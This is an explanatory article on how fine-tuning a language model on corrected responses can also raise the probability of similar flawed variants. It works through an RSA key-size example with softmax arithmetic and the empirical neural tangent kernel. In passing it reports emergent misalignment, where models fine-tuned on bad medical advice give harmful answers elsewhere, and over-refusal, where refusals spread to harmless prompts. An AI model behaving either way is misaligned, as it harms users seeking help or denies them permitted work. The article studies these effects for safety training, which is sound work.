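# Does training on corrected behaviour also reinforce its nearby flawed variants?

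## What does it mean to train on a corrected response, and what counts as spillover?

Developers often improve a language model by fine-tuning it on corrected responses, which are outputs whose faults a person, a program or another model has fixed. This makes the model more likely to produce the corrected text. But the model uses the same parameters for all its outputs, so fine-tuning can also change the probability of text that is not in the training data, including the faulty original. Spillover occurs when training on a corrected response makes such a flawed variant more likely.

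A small security fix will serve as the example. He, Vero and colleagues (2024), in *Instruction Tuning for Secure Code Generation*, adapted it from a commit (a recorded change to a program's source) on the code-sharing site GitHub. The prompt asks for a Python function that generates an RSA key. RSA is an encryption scheme whose security rests on the difficulty of factoring a very large number, and the key size is the length of that number in bits. Both versions of the function load RSA from the Cryptodome library, generate a key and return it. They differ in one argument:

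```
key = RSA.generate(bits=1024)   # flawed variant
key = RSA.generate(bits=2048)   # corrected response
```

The flaw is real. Standards bodies disallowed 1024-bit keys in 2013, according to ITPro's *Microsoft deprecates 1024-bit Windows RSA keys*. *A Scenario-Based Evaluation of CRQC+AI Vulnerability Spectrum for TLS 1.3 Cryptographic Dependencies* (2026) puts the cost of breaking one at about $30 million of computing. Kovacs (2026) reported in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* that AI agents have since found cheaper attacks. Keys of 2048 bits remain secure for now, but "corrected" always means correct by the standards of the day. NIST (2026), the US standards agency, is urging organisations to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, which would replace RSA at any key size.

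### How a model gives a response a probability

A language model reads and writes text as tokens: words, pieces of words, digits and symbols from a fixed vocabulary. At each position the network turns the text so far into one number for every token in the vocabulary. These numbers are the logits, and they can take any value. The softmax function converts them into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}}$$

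Here $z_i$ is the logit of token $i$. The probabilities add up to one, so one token's probability can rise only if the probability of others falls. This trade-off is between tokens at the same position, after the same preceding text.

The probability of a whole response $y$ to a prompt $x$ is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each conditional on the prompt and on the tokens before it. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum:

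$$\log P(y \mid x) = \sum_t \log P(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

A log-probability is never above zero, and values closer to zero mean a likelier response.

Suppose 1024 and 2048 are one token each. (Many models split numerals into several tokens, but the argument is essentially the same.) The two functions then share every token before the key size, which is the divergence token, the first at which they differ. The tokens before it contribute identical terms to both sums. The closing bracket and the return line are also the same in both functions, but they follow different numbers, so the model can give them slightly different probabilities.

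### What supervised fine-tuning changes

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) takes prompts with target responses and adjusts the parameters so that the targets become more probable. The quantity it minimises, the loss, is the negative log-probability of the target, averaged over the training examples. The gradient of the loss gives, for each parameter, the rate at which the loss would change if that parameter moved slightly. A gradient step moves all the parameters $\theta$ at once, a short distance in the direction that lowers the loss $L$:

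$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta - \eta \, \nabla_\theta L$$

The learning rate $\eta$ sets the length of the step.

When a model trains on the RSA fix, the loss covers every token of the 2048-bit function, including the import line and function header that the flawed version shares. The number 1024 does not appear in that function. Softmax puts 1024 at a disadvantage at the token where the two versions diverge, because it competes with 2048 there, but no term in the loss specifically targets 1024's probability. *Discriminative Finetuning of Generative Large Language Models* (Guo, Hong and colleagues, 2025) calls this optimisation "one-sided". Its example is a question about whether 9.11 or 9.9 is bigger, where the right and wrong answers differ only in the last token. A model can learn to give the right ending a higher probability while the wrong one stays quite likely.

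Training on the right answer may even make the wrong one more likely. Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024), in *ORPO*, fine-tuned a 350-million-parameter model on only the preferred response from each pair in a set of dialogue responses, and the log-probability of the rejected responses rose too. Each pair contained two separate replies to the same conversation rather than a flawed reply and a minimally corrected version of it, so part of the rise probably came from the model learning the general style of the dialogues.

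### Three measures that can disagree

A developer who wants to know whether such training made the flaw worse could check whether the flawed variant's own log-probability is higher after training than before, which would be spillover by definition.

The margin is the corrected response's log-probability minus the flawed variant's. *Pairwise Reference Alignment as a Model-Level Ordinal Observable* (2026) explains that a margin of 0 means the two responses are equally probable, and a margin of log 2 (about 0.69) means the corrected one is twice as probable. Because the margin depends only on the ratio of the two probabilities, it doesn't show whether either response has become more or less likely than before.

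Another measure is how often the flaw appears when the model writes freely. He and colleagues sampled 100 programs for each test scenario, discarded those that would not parse or compile, and used CodeQL, a tool that inspects code without executing it, to find the vulnerable ones. They sampled at a temperature of 0.4. Temperature divides the logits before the softmax, and values below one concentrate the samples on the more likely tokens. A sampled rate counts the flaw in any wording, whereas a log-probability applies to one exact string. For example, a function that uses 1024 bits is just as vulnerable under another name and with a different layout.

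An invented example shows how the measures can differ. Suppose training raises the model's chance of writing the exact opening that the two functions share from 1% to 5%. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that once the model has written the key size, the text that follows is certain.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the shared opening | 1% | 5% |
| Probability of 2048 after that opening | 50% | 80% |
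| Probability of 1024 after that opening | 40% | 15% |
| Probability of the corrected response | 0.5% | 4% |
| Probability of the flawed variant | 0.4% | 0.75% |
| Log-probability of the flawed variant | −5.52 | −4.89 |
| Margin | 0.22 | 1.67 |

The model has learned the right lesson about key sizes, and the margin has improved a great deal. But the exact flawed function is almost twice as likely as before, because it begins with the same lines as the training target.

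The sampled rate depends on what happened to the other ways of writing the function, which still make up 95% of the outputs. Suppose 40% of them used 1024 bits before training. The overall rate then falls from 40% to 15% if the lesson carried over to them in full, but only to about 39% if it did not carry over at all.

The measures can diverge in other ways in real training runs. *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) tracked 100 pairs of responses while training the small model GPT-2 Medium with direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that widens the margin between a preferred and a rejected response. The average gap in log-probability between the two grew from 11.7 to 128.6, but both responses became less probable. The preferred responses fell from −247.2 to −308.3 and the rejected ones from −258.9 to −436.9. The gap alone would not have shown whether both had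 risen or fallen.

A log-probability of −247 is a chance of about one in 10^107, so nobody will ever sample that exact response. For long texts, the log-probability of a particular flawed string is useful mainly for showing which way training is shifting the model. The rate of flawed responses among samples is a better guide to what users will see.

### Which outputs count as neighbours

The RSA pair is the closest case, since its two responses are nearly identical and answer the same prompt. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) created near-copies by swapping synonyms and punctuation in a preferred response, and compared them with independently written responses to the same prompt. In its single-example case with independent responses, one training step had a negligible effect on the unrelated response. The near-copies keep the meaning of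 the original. A flawed variant is a harder case because it is just as close in wording but differs in the one respect that matters.

The same flaw can also appear on a similar prompt. For example, a model trained on the RSA fix may still write the flawed key size when asked for a script that sets up keys for a web server. Ren (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, describes learning in general as the influence of one training example on another, observed example. In Ren's analysis, that influence depends on how similar the two examples are and how strongly the training example pushes the model. A correction can also spread too far this way. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) applies the same analysis to over-refusal, in which a model that has learned to refuse harmful requests also refuses harmless ones that resemble them.

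The loosest kind of neighbour shares a flawed disposition with the training data, but not its wording or topic. Fine-tuning on bad medical advice can make a model give harmful answers to unrelated questions, an effect called emergent misalignment. To test how corrections affect it, Epifano (2026), in *Correct, Don't Delete*, fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter model on an equal mixture of bad medical advice and ordinary chat, then repeated the training with a quarter of the bad answers either deleted or replaced by corrected ones. On 56 general questions, the model trained on the original mixture gave misaligned answers 28.5% of the time. The rate was 26.8% with deletion, a change too small to distinguish from zero over three training runs, and 19.5% with correction.

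In this case, the corrected responses made a distant flaw less frequent. But that frequency was measured by sampling responses and having another model judge them, which doesn't show whether any particular piece of bad advice became more or less probable. Three quarters of the bad answers also stayed in the training data, so the corrections limited the damage of a harmful fine-tune but did not make the model better than it was before fine-tuning.

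### Where corrected responses come from

Some corrections are human edits. An annotator can repair a model's draft, and programmers produce corrections whenever they patch a vulnerability. He et al. searched more than 145 million GitHub commits for such patches. Keyword matching and limits on the size of the change left about 150,000 commits. CodeQL then confirmed 1,211 cases in which a vulnerability was present before the commit and gone after it, and rebalancing and cleaning reduced these to 465 pairs. On average, the two versions in a pair differ in about 9% of their tokens.

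Models now write many corrections. Epifano gave a rewriting model each question with its bad answer and asked for a safe and accurate replacement in the same format and tone, within 25% of the original length. *Stick to What You Know* (2026) edits less, using a rewriter to cut only the claims in a response that the model about to be trained does not know. Revision does not always improve a response. *FINEST* (2026) had GPT-4o refine responses on sensitive topics using a detailed evaluation, and in one comparison the originals still did better.

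Filtering selects from a model's responses without editing them. *Aryabhata* (2025), which presents a model for mathematics exams, samples four solutions to each question and trains only on those whose final answer is correct. *STAR-S* (2026) similarly keeps the samples in which a safety classifier judges that the model refused a harmful request or helped with a harmless one. Its training examples also contain flawed reasoning, which the model reads as context, but the loss skips those tokens so that the model does not learn to produce them.

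The source of the corrected response matters for spillover because it determines how much text the corrected and flawed versions share. A patch or local rewrite keeps nearly all of the flawed text, so most of the training signal falls on tokens that also appear in the flawed version. Two independently sampled solutions may diverge at the first word.

### Why it matters for safety training

Safety training relies heavily on such data, such as sound advice in place of dangerous advice, refusals in place of harmful instructions, and patched code in place of vulnerable code. How much a developer should worry about a rise in the flawed variant's probability depends on where the extra probability came from. In the RSA example, it came from other functions that were just as likely to contain the flaw, so the rise did little harm. But if the model had almost always declined the request before training,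 corrected answers would teach it to attempt the task, and some of its attempts would contain a flaw it had rarely, if ever, produced before. This could happen even while the margin improved throughout training.

The training loss can fall even when the model's behaviour gets worse. *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) describes DPO runs meant only to make two models refuse unsafe prompts. The loss went down, but the refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. For most of the prompts, the preferred and rejected responses were both refusals, so lowering the probability of the rejected refusal also lowered the probability of the similar, preferred one.

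## How can the flawed variant gain probability when only the corrected one is trained?

Fine-tuning on a corrected response moves probability to it from other outputs, but the flawed variant can gain probability too. The two responses share most of their text, so making that text more likely helps raise the probability of both. Where they differ, training can also take so much probability from a third token that both the corrected and flawed tokens gain. Both effects follow from the arithmetic of probabilities, even if the model doesn't treat the two responses as similar.

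### Gains from the shared text

A response's log-probability is a sum over its tokens, so it splits into parts. In the flawed RSA function, the prefix is everything before the key size, the divergence token is 1024, and the suffix is the closing bracket and the return line:

$$\log P(\text{flawed}) = \log P(\text{prefix}) + \log P(1024 \mid \text{prefix}) + \log P(\text{suffix} \mid \text{prefix}, 1024)$$

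The corrected function has the same expression with 2048 in place of 1024, and its first term is identical. If Δ is the change that training causes, the flawed function becomes likelier whenever

$$\Delta \log P(\text{prefix}) + \Delta \log P(\text{suffix} \mid \text{prefix}, 1024) > -\Delta \log P(1024 \mid \text{prefix})$$

The flawed variant becomes more likely only if its gain on the shared text exceeds its loss at the divergence token. The figures below are invented and assume that the suffix is equally likely after either key size.

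| | Before training | After training | Change in log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefix | 0.10 | 0.40 | +1.39 |
| 2048 after the prefix | 0.30 | 0.60 | +0.69 |
| 1024 after the prefix | 0.60 | 0.35 | −0.54 |
| Suffix | 0.80 | 0.90 | +0.12 |
| Corrected function | 0.024 | 0.216 | +2.20 |
| Flawed function | 0.048 | 0.126 | +0.97 |

Training has cut the probability of 1024 by almost half at the point where the model chooses a key size. But the prefix is now four times as likely, so the flawed function is still more than two and a half times as likely as before. The margin still improves, because the flawed function's share of the pair's combined probability falls from 67% to 37%. Training would have had to push 1024 below about 13% to keep the flawed function from gaining probability.

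The prefix gain is automatic, since both functions begin with the same tokens after the same prompt. The suffix gain requires the model to apply what it learns about the return line after 2048, as it appears in the training data, to the same line after 1024. This makes little difference here, since without this transfer the flawed function would end at 0.112 instead of 0.126.

Such gains can be larger in longer texts. Suppose the two versions share 100 tokens and training raises the probability of each token from 0.90 to 0.95. The shared text becomes about 220 times as likely, so the flawed version still gains probability unless the probability of 1024 falls from 60% to below 0.3%. Real corrections, such as the security patches that He and colleagues collected, often share this much text with the flawed version.

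Standard fine-tuning weights every token of the corrected response equally in the loss, so it does not concentrate on the tokens that matter. *GAW-PO* (2026) similarly criticises DPO for giving every token of a rejected response the same weight, whether or not that token is the reason for the rejection. But DPO differs from supervised fine-tuning in its effect on the prefix. In *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024) split a pair of responses in the same way, into the text before, at and after a single differing token. In DPO, the preferred response raises the probability of the prefix and the rejected one lowers it by the same amount, so to a first approximation it does not change, whereas supervised fine-tuning only raises it.

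Yuan and colleagues also tested how the parts of a response interact by training GPT-2 small to label the sentiment of tweets, using pairs such as "It has a positive sentiment based on my judgement" and the same sentence with "negative". For each token they computed the gradient of its log-probability, which is the direction to move the parameters to make that token more likely. The gradients for the shared words pointed in similar directions, and some nearly coincided, while those for "positive" and "negative" pointed in opposing directions.

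The overall alignment between two whole responses is positive when a small fine-tuning step on one would also raise the probability of the other. It was negative when each response was a single word and positive when a shared ending followed that word, and it grew as the ending became longer. These measurements come from models during DPO training, so the exact values may not hold for supervised fine-tuning, but they fit the decomposition well.

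### Competition at a single token

The flawed token can also gain at the divergence point itself. To see how, treat the logits at that one position as parameters that training can move freely. The log-probability of token $i$ is its logit minus a term that all tokens share:

$$\log p_i = z_i - \log \sum_k e^{z_k}$$

Supervised fine-tuning raises the log-probability of the corrected token, $c$. Differentiating $\log p_c$ gives $1 - p_c$ for the corrected token's own logit and $-p_j$ for the logit of any other token $j$. A gradient step of size $\eta$ therefore changes the logits by

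$$\Delta z_c = \eta(1 - p_c), \qquad \Delta z_j = -\eta p_j \quad (j \neq c)$$

The step pushes every other logit down, in proportion to that token's current probability. The next question is what this does to the probabilities. *Predictive Divergence Masks for LLM RL* (2026) proves the rule needed here, which holds for any small movement of the logits:

$$\Delta \log p_i \approx \Delta z_i - \sum_j p_j \Delta z_j$$

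A token gains if its logit rises by more than the average logit, or falls by less, where the average weights each token by its probability. For the fine-tuning step, that average is

$$\sum_j p_j \Delta z_j = \eta p_c - \eta \sum_j p_j^2$$

Subtracting it from the flawed token's own change, $-\eta p_f$, gives

$$\Delta \log p_f \approx \eta \left( \sum_j p_j^2 - p_c - p_f \right)$$

The sum is over the whole vocabulary. It is close to 1 when one token has nearly all the probability and close to 0 when the probability is spread thinly over many tokens.

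Two starting points give opposite results. In one, the model almost always passes a variable as the key size, so the function's caller chooses it. In the other, the model usually chooses 1024 and gives the remaining probability to 512, an even weaker key size.

| Starting point | Token | Probability | Change in logit | Change in log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A variable dominates | 2048 | 0.05 | +0.95η | +1.715η |
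| | 1024 | 0.05 | −0.05η | +0.715η |
| | variable | 0.90 | −0.90η | −0.135η |
| 1024 dominates | 2048 | 0.30 | +0.70η | +0.86η |
| | 1024 | 0.60 | −0.60η | −0.44η |
| | 512 | 0.10 | −0.10η | +0.06η |

When the variable has most of the probability, training lowers its logit and hardly changes the logit for 1024, so 1024 gains part of the probability that the variable loses. With η = 0.1, 1024 rises from 5% to about 5.4%. If 1024 has most of the probability instead, most of the decrease falls on its own logit and it loses probability.

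The margin between 2048 and 1024 improves in both cases, by 1.0η and 1.3η. The same formula applies to any token other than the target. Training on the fix makes the common flaw less likely, but it also slightly raises the probability of the 512-bit key, a rarer and worse flaw (last row of the table).

Hong and colleagues found that rejected responses became more likely in their dialogue experiment, which they attributed to the fine-tuning loss not penalizing them. The formula shows that the softmax does push the probability of these responses down, but the push is proportional to that probability, so it is weak when the flaw is unlikely.

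Changing the shape of the loss would not remove the problem. *Gradients Must Earn Their Influence* (2026) considers fine-tuning losses that are decreasing functions of the target token's probability, such as its negative logarithm. By the chain rule, these losses all move the logits in the same direction and differ only in the size of the step. Whether 1024 gains or loses probability at a given starting point therefore doesn't depend on which of them is used.

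In a real network, the logits are not free parameters. *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* (Ren and Sutherland, 2025) derives the same logit update for the simpler case where training changes only the network's last layer and the input to that layer stays fixed. The step size is then η times the squared length of that input vector. When the whole network is trained, a step also changes logits at other positions and for other prompts, because they all depend on the same parameters. The empirical neural tangent kernel (eNTK), the subject of the next section, describes that part of the change.

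### How much a third option has to dominate

The sum of squared probabilities cannot exceed the largest probability. So the flawed token can gain probability only if some other token is more likely than the flawed and corrected tokens combined. If the flawed token is already the model's most likely choice, a small training step on the corrected token always lowers the flawed token's probability.

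The flawed token always gains probability if a third token has more than about 58% of the probability. But that probability has to be concentrated on one token. If 2048 and 1024 have 5% each and the remaining 90% is spread evenly over ninety other tokens, the sum of squares is only 0.014, and the log-probability of 1024 falls by 0.086η.

This condition is easy to miss because common simplifying assumptions rule it out. Yuan and colleagues prove a theorem about single-token responses that assumes the model spreads its probability evenly over $M$ tokens. The formula above then gives a change of −η/M, which matches their result up to the factor for the length of the input vector. The flawed token's probability falls for every $M$, but only because an even spread leaves no dominant third option.

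Ren and Sutherland likewise ran a toy classifier with 50 classes and random starting weights. One step towards a target class raised that class's probability and lowered all the others, a pattern they describe as consistent across settings. Another class can gain probability only if the starting distribution is lopsided and the step is not too large. For example, a single step with η = 3 would lower 1024 from 5% to 4.4% in the example where the variable dominates.

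Other kinds of training produce similar side effects. *Distillation as Probability Transport* (2026) analyses a loss that raises one token's logit, lowers another's by the same amount and leaves the other logits unchanged. The probabilities of the remaining tokens still change, and they rise if the lowered token was the likelier of the two. For instance, if 1024 has a probability of 60% and 2048 has 30%, lowering the logit of 1024 and raising that of 2048 by the same amount would also make 512 more likely.

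Correct answers can be bystanders too. *F-GRPO* (Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues, 2026) studies reinforcement learning in which a model samples a group of answers and training favours the correct ones. The paper simulates a softmax over 128,000 possible actions, 10,000 of them correct. The total probability of the correct actions rose for every group size. With intermediate group sizes, however, the gains were concentrated on a small subset of the correct actions, while other correct actions became less likely than at the start. The paper attributes part of this to softmax normalisation. The arithmetic depends only on probabilities and on which answers the training step rewards, so it does not favour flawed bystanders over correct ones.

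### Why the model's starting habits matter

The shared text can gain more probability when it starts out unlikely. If the prefix has a probability of 10%, the model usually writes something else, and training can shift probability from those other outputs to the prefix. If the prefix and suffix each start at 90%, the shared text can become at most 1.23 times as likely, however long training lasts. A fall in the probability of 1024 from 60% to below 49% would then make the flawed function rarer.

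Spillover is therefore most likely when the model used to do something other than the flawed or corrected version, such as declining the request, asking a question or solving the problem in another way. It is weakest when the flaw is already the model's habit. This makes it less of a concern when developers use corrections to fix mistakes that a model makes all the time, which is a common use, than when they train a model on corrected versions of mistakes that it rarely made.

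Who wrote the corrected response should matter for the same reason. If an editor changes one number in the model's own draft, the model already found most of the remaining tokens likely, so training can raise their probability only a little. A correction in another writer's style contains more unlikely tokens, so training can raise the probability of the shared text more. But even a draft the model wrote can have a tiny probability as an exact string if it is long, so small gains on many tokens can still add up.

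### Why the rise fades

Each training step changes the logits less as the corrected token becomes more likely. The absolute logit changes in a step sum to $2\eta(1 - p_c)$, which is 1.9η when the corrected token, 2048, has a probability of 5% and 0.02η when it has a probability of 99%.

The effect on 1024 also changes direction, because the third option gradually loses its dominance. The table below shows the result of repeating the training step from the starting point where a variable dominates. It uses the exact softmax rather than the small-step approximation, with a large η of 1 so that the changes show quickly.

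| Steps taken | 2048 | 1024 | Variable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0% | 5.0% | 90.0% |
| 1 | 23.8% | 8.8% | 67.4% |
| 2 | 54.6% | 8.6% | 36.8% |
| 3 | 72.1% | 6.6% | 21.3% |
| 4 | 80.3% | 5.2% | 14.5% |
| 5 | 84.8% | 4.3% | 10.9% |

The flawed token's probability rises to an early peak, then falls below its starting point. A developer who compared only the first and last rows would miss the rise. One who stopped training after a step or two would have a model that chose 1024 considerably more often than before.

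Gains on the shared text are also limited because no probability can exceed one, while the log-probability of 1024 can fall without limit. In the RSA example with the 10% prefix, the flawed function started at a probability of 4.8%. It cannot be more likely than the token 1024 is where the two functions diverge, so once that token's probability falls below 4.8%, the flawed function must be less likely than it was at the start. If training made the corrected function certain, every other response to that prompt would have a probability of zero.

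Ren and Sutherland found a similar rise and fall when they fine-tuned language models on preferred responses alone. The log-probabilities of dispreferred responses and of rephrasings of the preferred ones rose slightly at first and then declined, though none of these texts was in the training data. Ren and Sutherland explain the early rise by suggesting that training on one response also raises the probability of similar ones, and that this effect weakens as the model fits its targets. The toy example produces the same rise and fall at a single position without representing similarity between responses, so the pattern alone cannot confirm their explanation.

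Real fine-tuning also stops well before the corrected response reaches a probability of 1, often after only a few passes through the data. How far a flawed variant moves along this curve depends on the learning rate, the number of passes and how unlikely the corrected response was initially.

### When a likelier prefix makes no difference

Supervised fine-tuning uses teacher forcing, in which the model predicts each token of the target response given the tokens before it. Ren and Sutherland point out that these earlier tokens are supplied rather than sampled from the model. The model therefore learns to prefer 2048 after the prefix even if it would seldom have written that prefix itself. Training changes both how often the model writes the prefix and what it writes next, and these two changes can affect users very differently.

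In a code-completion tool, for example, the programmer may already have typed the import line and the function header. The prefix is then part of the prompt, so its probability no longer matters. With the figures from the first table, the chance that the tool completes the line with 1024 falls from 60% to 35%, even though the probability of the complete flawed function, measured from the original request, rises.

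The prefix may also matter little when the model writes the whole function. If the extra probability came from other functions that were just as likely to use a 1024-bit key, the overall rate of flawed functions falls, as in the previous section's example.

The result is different if the model's other outputs were all refusals or questions about what the user needed. In that case, the share of responses with a flawed key size rises from 6% before training (10% × 60%) to 14% afterwards (40% × 35%). The probability of the prefix changes by the same amount in both cases, so only samples of what the model wrote before training can show which case applies.

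A developer can separate the two kinds of change by recording log-probabilities token by token, before and after training. If the rise comes entirely from the prefix, the next step is to find out which outputs lost probability. A rise at the divergence token is a more direct warning, because the model has become more likely to produce the flaw even when the user supplies everything before it. Explicit negatives are meant to prevent this by directly lowering the flawed token's probability. In the simplest case, they apply the same softmax step with its sign reversed, as *Gradient-Gated DPO* (Mouiche and Bahi, 2026) does in a toy classifier. The reversed step also has side effects.

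## What does the tangent kernel say about which responses move together?

A training step that makes one response more likely also changes the probability of others, because a network computes all its logits from the same parameters. The empirical neural tangent kernel (eNTK) measures how strongly training on one output affects another.

Take a network with a single output $f$. A gradient step on a training example $u$ moves the parameters along the gradient of $f$ at $u$:

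$$\Delta\theta = -\eta \, \frac{\partial L}{\partial f(u)} \, \nabla_\theta f(u)$$

If the step is short, the output on another example $o$ changes by roughly the inner product of its own gradient with that movement:

$$\Delta f(o) \approx -\eta \, \frac{\partial L}{\partial f(u)} \, \langle \nabla_\theta f(o), \nabla_\theta f(u) \rangle$$

The inner product on the right is the kernel. It is positive when the same parameter changes would raise both outputs, negative when raising one would lower the other, and near zero when a training step on one hardly affects the other. It is called "empirical" because the gradients come from an actual network with its current parameters. The original theory concerned infinitely wide networks, whose kernel stays fixed during training.

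### Three factors in one training step

A language model has a logit for every token in its vocabulary, so the kernel between two positions is a matrix. Each entry compares the gradient of one token's logit at the observed position with the gradient of another token's logit at the trained position. Ren and Sutherland combine this matrix with the softmax to get the change in log-probabilities at the observed position:

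$$\Delta \log p(o) \approx -\eta \, A(o) \, K(o,u) \, G(u)$$

The last factor in the formula, $G$, is the gradient of the loss with respect to the logits at the trained position. For supervised fine-tuning, it is the model's predicted probabilities minus a vector with a 1 for the target token and 0 elsewhere. With the formula's minus sign, it gives the same logit changes as in the previous section. $G$, which Ren compares to a force in physics, weakens as the model learns the target.

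The kernel $K$ maps the push at the trained position to changes in logits at the observed one. $A$ converts those changes into changes in log-probabilities, using the earlier rule that a token's log-probability rises only if its logit rises by more than the average. If the two positions are the same and $K$ is the identity matrix, the formula reduces to the one in the previous section.

Ren and Sutherland treat $K$ as the model's own measure of similarity between examples, and summarise it by its Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The norm measures the strength of an influence but not its direction. In their language-model experiments, training on ordinary text made scrambled sequences of words much less likely, especially late in training. High similarity under the kernel therefore does not always mean that two responses become more likely together.

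### An example with handwritten digits

Ren and Sutherland illustrate the decomposition with MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. They trained LeNet, a small image classifier, and looked at how one training step on an image of a 4 changed its predictions for other images. The label 4 became more likely for other 4s, but also for 9s, because the two digits look alike and the kernel between them is large. Predictions for dissimilar digits barely changed. Over a full training run these small effects added up, and the trained model gave noticeably more probability to the wrong digit for pairs such as 4 and 9 or 5 and 3.

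They use this result to explain why fine-tuning on one response also makes similar responses more likely. The comparison needs some care because, in the image example, the training label spread to a similar image. In a language model, the text so far corresponds to the image and the next token to the label.

In the RSA example, the closing bracket after 1024 is like the image of a 9. Its context resembles the trained one, so what the model learns about the bracket after 2048 carries over to it. But the text before the key size is the same in both functions, so 1024 and 2048 are more like two labels for a single image, and training on 2048 pushes the model towards 2048 and away from 1024.

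A large kernel value can therefore help. If the prompt about setting up keys for a web server produces a similar context just before the key size, the preference for 2048 should spread to that prompt too. Refusals can spread in the same way, including to similar prompts that the model should answer.

### From single tokens to whole responses

To handle a whole response, Ren and Sutherland join the prompt and response into one sequence, written $\chi$. The change at position $m$ of the observed sequence is a sum over all the trained positions $l$:

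$$[\Delta \log p(\chi_o)]_m \approx -\eta \sum_l A_m(\chi_o) \, K_{m,l}(\chi_o, \chi_u) \, G_l(\chi_u)$$

The prediction at each position depends only on the tokens before it, including earlier tokens of the response, so $K$ depends on the two responses as well as their prompts. We can therefore use $K$ to compare two responses to the same prompt, which is what we need for a correction and its flawed original.

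The expression becomes much simpler if the only question is whether one particular response gains probability. Adding up the changes for the tokens it contains gives

$$\Delta \log P(y_o) \approx \eta \, \langle g_o, g_u \rangle$$

where $g_o$ and $g_u$ are the gradients of the two responses' log-probabilities, each given its prompt. This inner product measures the alignment that Yuan and colleagues tested with sentiment labels.

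The same quantity separates spillover from the margin. Write $g_c$ for the gradient of the corrected response and $g_f$ for that of the flawed variant. A small step on the corrected response raises its own log-probability by $\eta \lVert g_c \rVert^2$ and changes the flawed variant's by $\eta \langle g_f, g_c \rangle$. There are three possible outcomes:

| Inner product of the two gradients | Flawed variant | Margin |
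|---|---|---|
| Negative | Falls | Improves |
| Between 0 and $\lVert g_c \rVert^2$ | Rises | Improves |
| Above $\lVert g_c \rVert^2$ | Rises | Worsens |

The middle row shows the pattern from the invented examples in earlier sections. The last row requires the flawed variant to have a larger gradient than the correction, which can happen if the model assigns the variant a lower probability.

### A calculation with the last layer

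A simplified model shows what makes the kernel large. Suppose the network turns the text so far into a vector $h$, the hidden state, and multiplies it by a matrix $W$ to get the logits, $z = Wh$. Row $i$ of $W$, written $w_i$, is the output embedding of token $i$, so the token's logit is $w_i \cdot h$. A training step changes both $W$ and $h$.

The step moves $W$ by $-\eta \, G h_u^\top$. At the observed position, this changes the logits by

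$$\Delta W h_o = -\eta \, (h_o \cdot h_u) \, G$$

The push from the trained position arrives unchanged except for its size, which depends on how much the two hidden states overlap.

The step also moves the trained hidden state, by $\eta (w_c - \bar{w})$. Here $w_c$ is the target token's embedding and $\bar{w}$ is the average embedding, weighted by the model's current probabilities. The earlier layers determine how much of this movement reaches the observed hidden state. If it arrives in the same direction, scaled by a single number $\kappa$, the kernel is

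$$K \approx (h_o \cdot h_u) \, I + \kappa \, W W^\top$$

The entries of $WW^\top$ are the dot products between output embeddings. In a real network, $\kappa$ would be a matrix, because the earlier layers can pass on some directions more than others.

Near-identical responses score high on the hidden-state term. The corrected and flawed functions have the same text before the divergence token, so their hidden states there are identical and have the largest overlap possible for vectors of that length. After that token, their contexts differ in only one token, and the hidden states probably remain close unless the later text depends on the number.

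The hidden-state term always raises the flawed variant's log-probability at tokens in the shared prefix, because both responses have the same target there. It usually lowers it at the divergence token, where the targets differ. If all hidden states have length one, the divergence token in the earlier example where 1024 dominates contributes −0.44η to the flawed function's log-probability. A prefix token that the model predicts with 90% confidence contributes only about +0.01η if the remaining probability is spread thinly. Ignoring influences between different positions, it would take about 44 such tokens to offset this decrease. Two would be enough if the model predicted each prefix token with 50% confidence.

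### When similar output embeddings raise the flawed token

The embedding term can raise 1024 even at the divergence token. Its effect on the log-probability of 1024 at the trained position is

$$\Delta \log p_f \approx \eta \kappa \, (w_f - \bar{w}) \cdot (w_c - \bar{w})$$

The flawed token gains if its embedding lies in the same direction from the average as the corrected token's. This is plausible for 1024 and 2048, since both numbers appear in similar code.

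In this example, each embedding has two coordinates. The first separates numbers from variables, and the second separates one number from another. The embedding is (1, 0.2) for 2048, (1, −0.2) for 1024 and (−1, 0) for the variable. As before, the variable starts with 90% of the probability and the two numbers with 5% each. In the table, κ and the length of the hidden state are both one.

| Token | Change from the hidden-state term | Change from the embedding term |
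|---|---|---|
| 2048 | +1.715η | +3.28η |
| 1024 | +0.715η | +3.20η |
| variable | −0.135η | −0.36η |

The embedding term mainly teaches the model to write a number here, so both numbers gain almost equally. It improves the margin by only 0.08η, compared with 1.0η for the hidden-state term.

This also weakens the previous section's rule that the flawed token can gain only if some third token is more likely than the flawed and corrected tokens combined. The rule holds when the logits are free. But suppose the probabilities are 20% for 2048, 40% for 1024 and 40% for the variable. The hidden-state term lowers the log-probability of 1024 by 0.24η, while the embedding term raises it by 0.60η, so it gains overall. The sizes of these terms are invented, and which is larger in practice depends on the network. When all the likely options are numbers, the shared coordinate no longer matters, and the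 embedding term can also lower the log-probability of 1024.

Hazelden, Driscoll and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Global Empirical NTK* that the kernel of a finite network contains a core built from the overlaps between the activations that its weights multiply. The result covers transformers, and they checked it on pretrained Pythia language models with up to 410 million parameters. So hidden-state overlap matters at every layer with weights, although the way signals travel through the network can strongly reshape that overlap's effect on the output.

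Gradients from preference data also suggest that preferred and rejected responses move together. *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization* subtracted the gradient of each rejected response from that of the preferred one, and over 90% of the entries in the result were near zero, in models from 124 million to 9 billion parameters. The paper attributes this to gradients cancelling on shared tokens. That is reasonable, but the difference would also be small wherever both gradients were already small. The CHES similarity score is also based on hidden states, and a later section uses it to predict when preference training lowers the probability of the preferred response.

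### Does the kernel stay stable during fine-tuning?

For one step of plain gradient descent, the error in the decomposition shrinks with the square of the learning rate. Predicting a whole training run from the initial kernel requires much stronger assumptions, because the gradients change as the parameters change.

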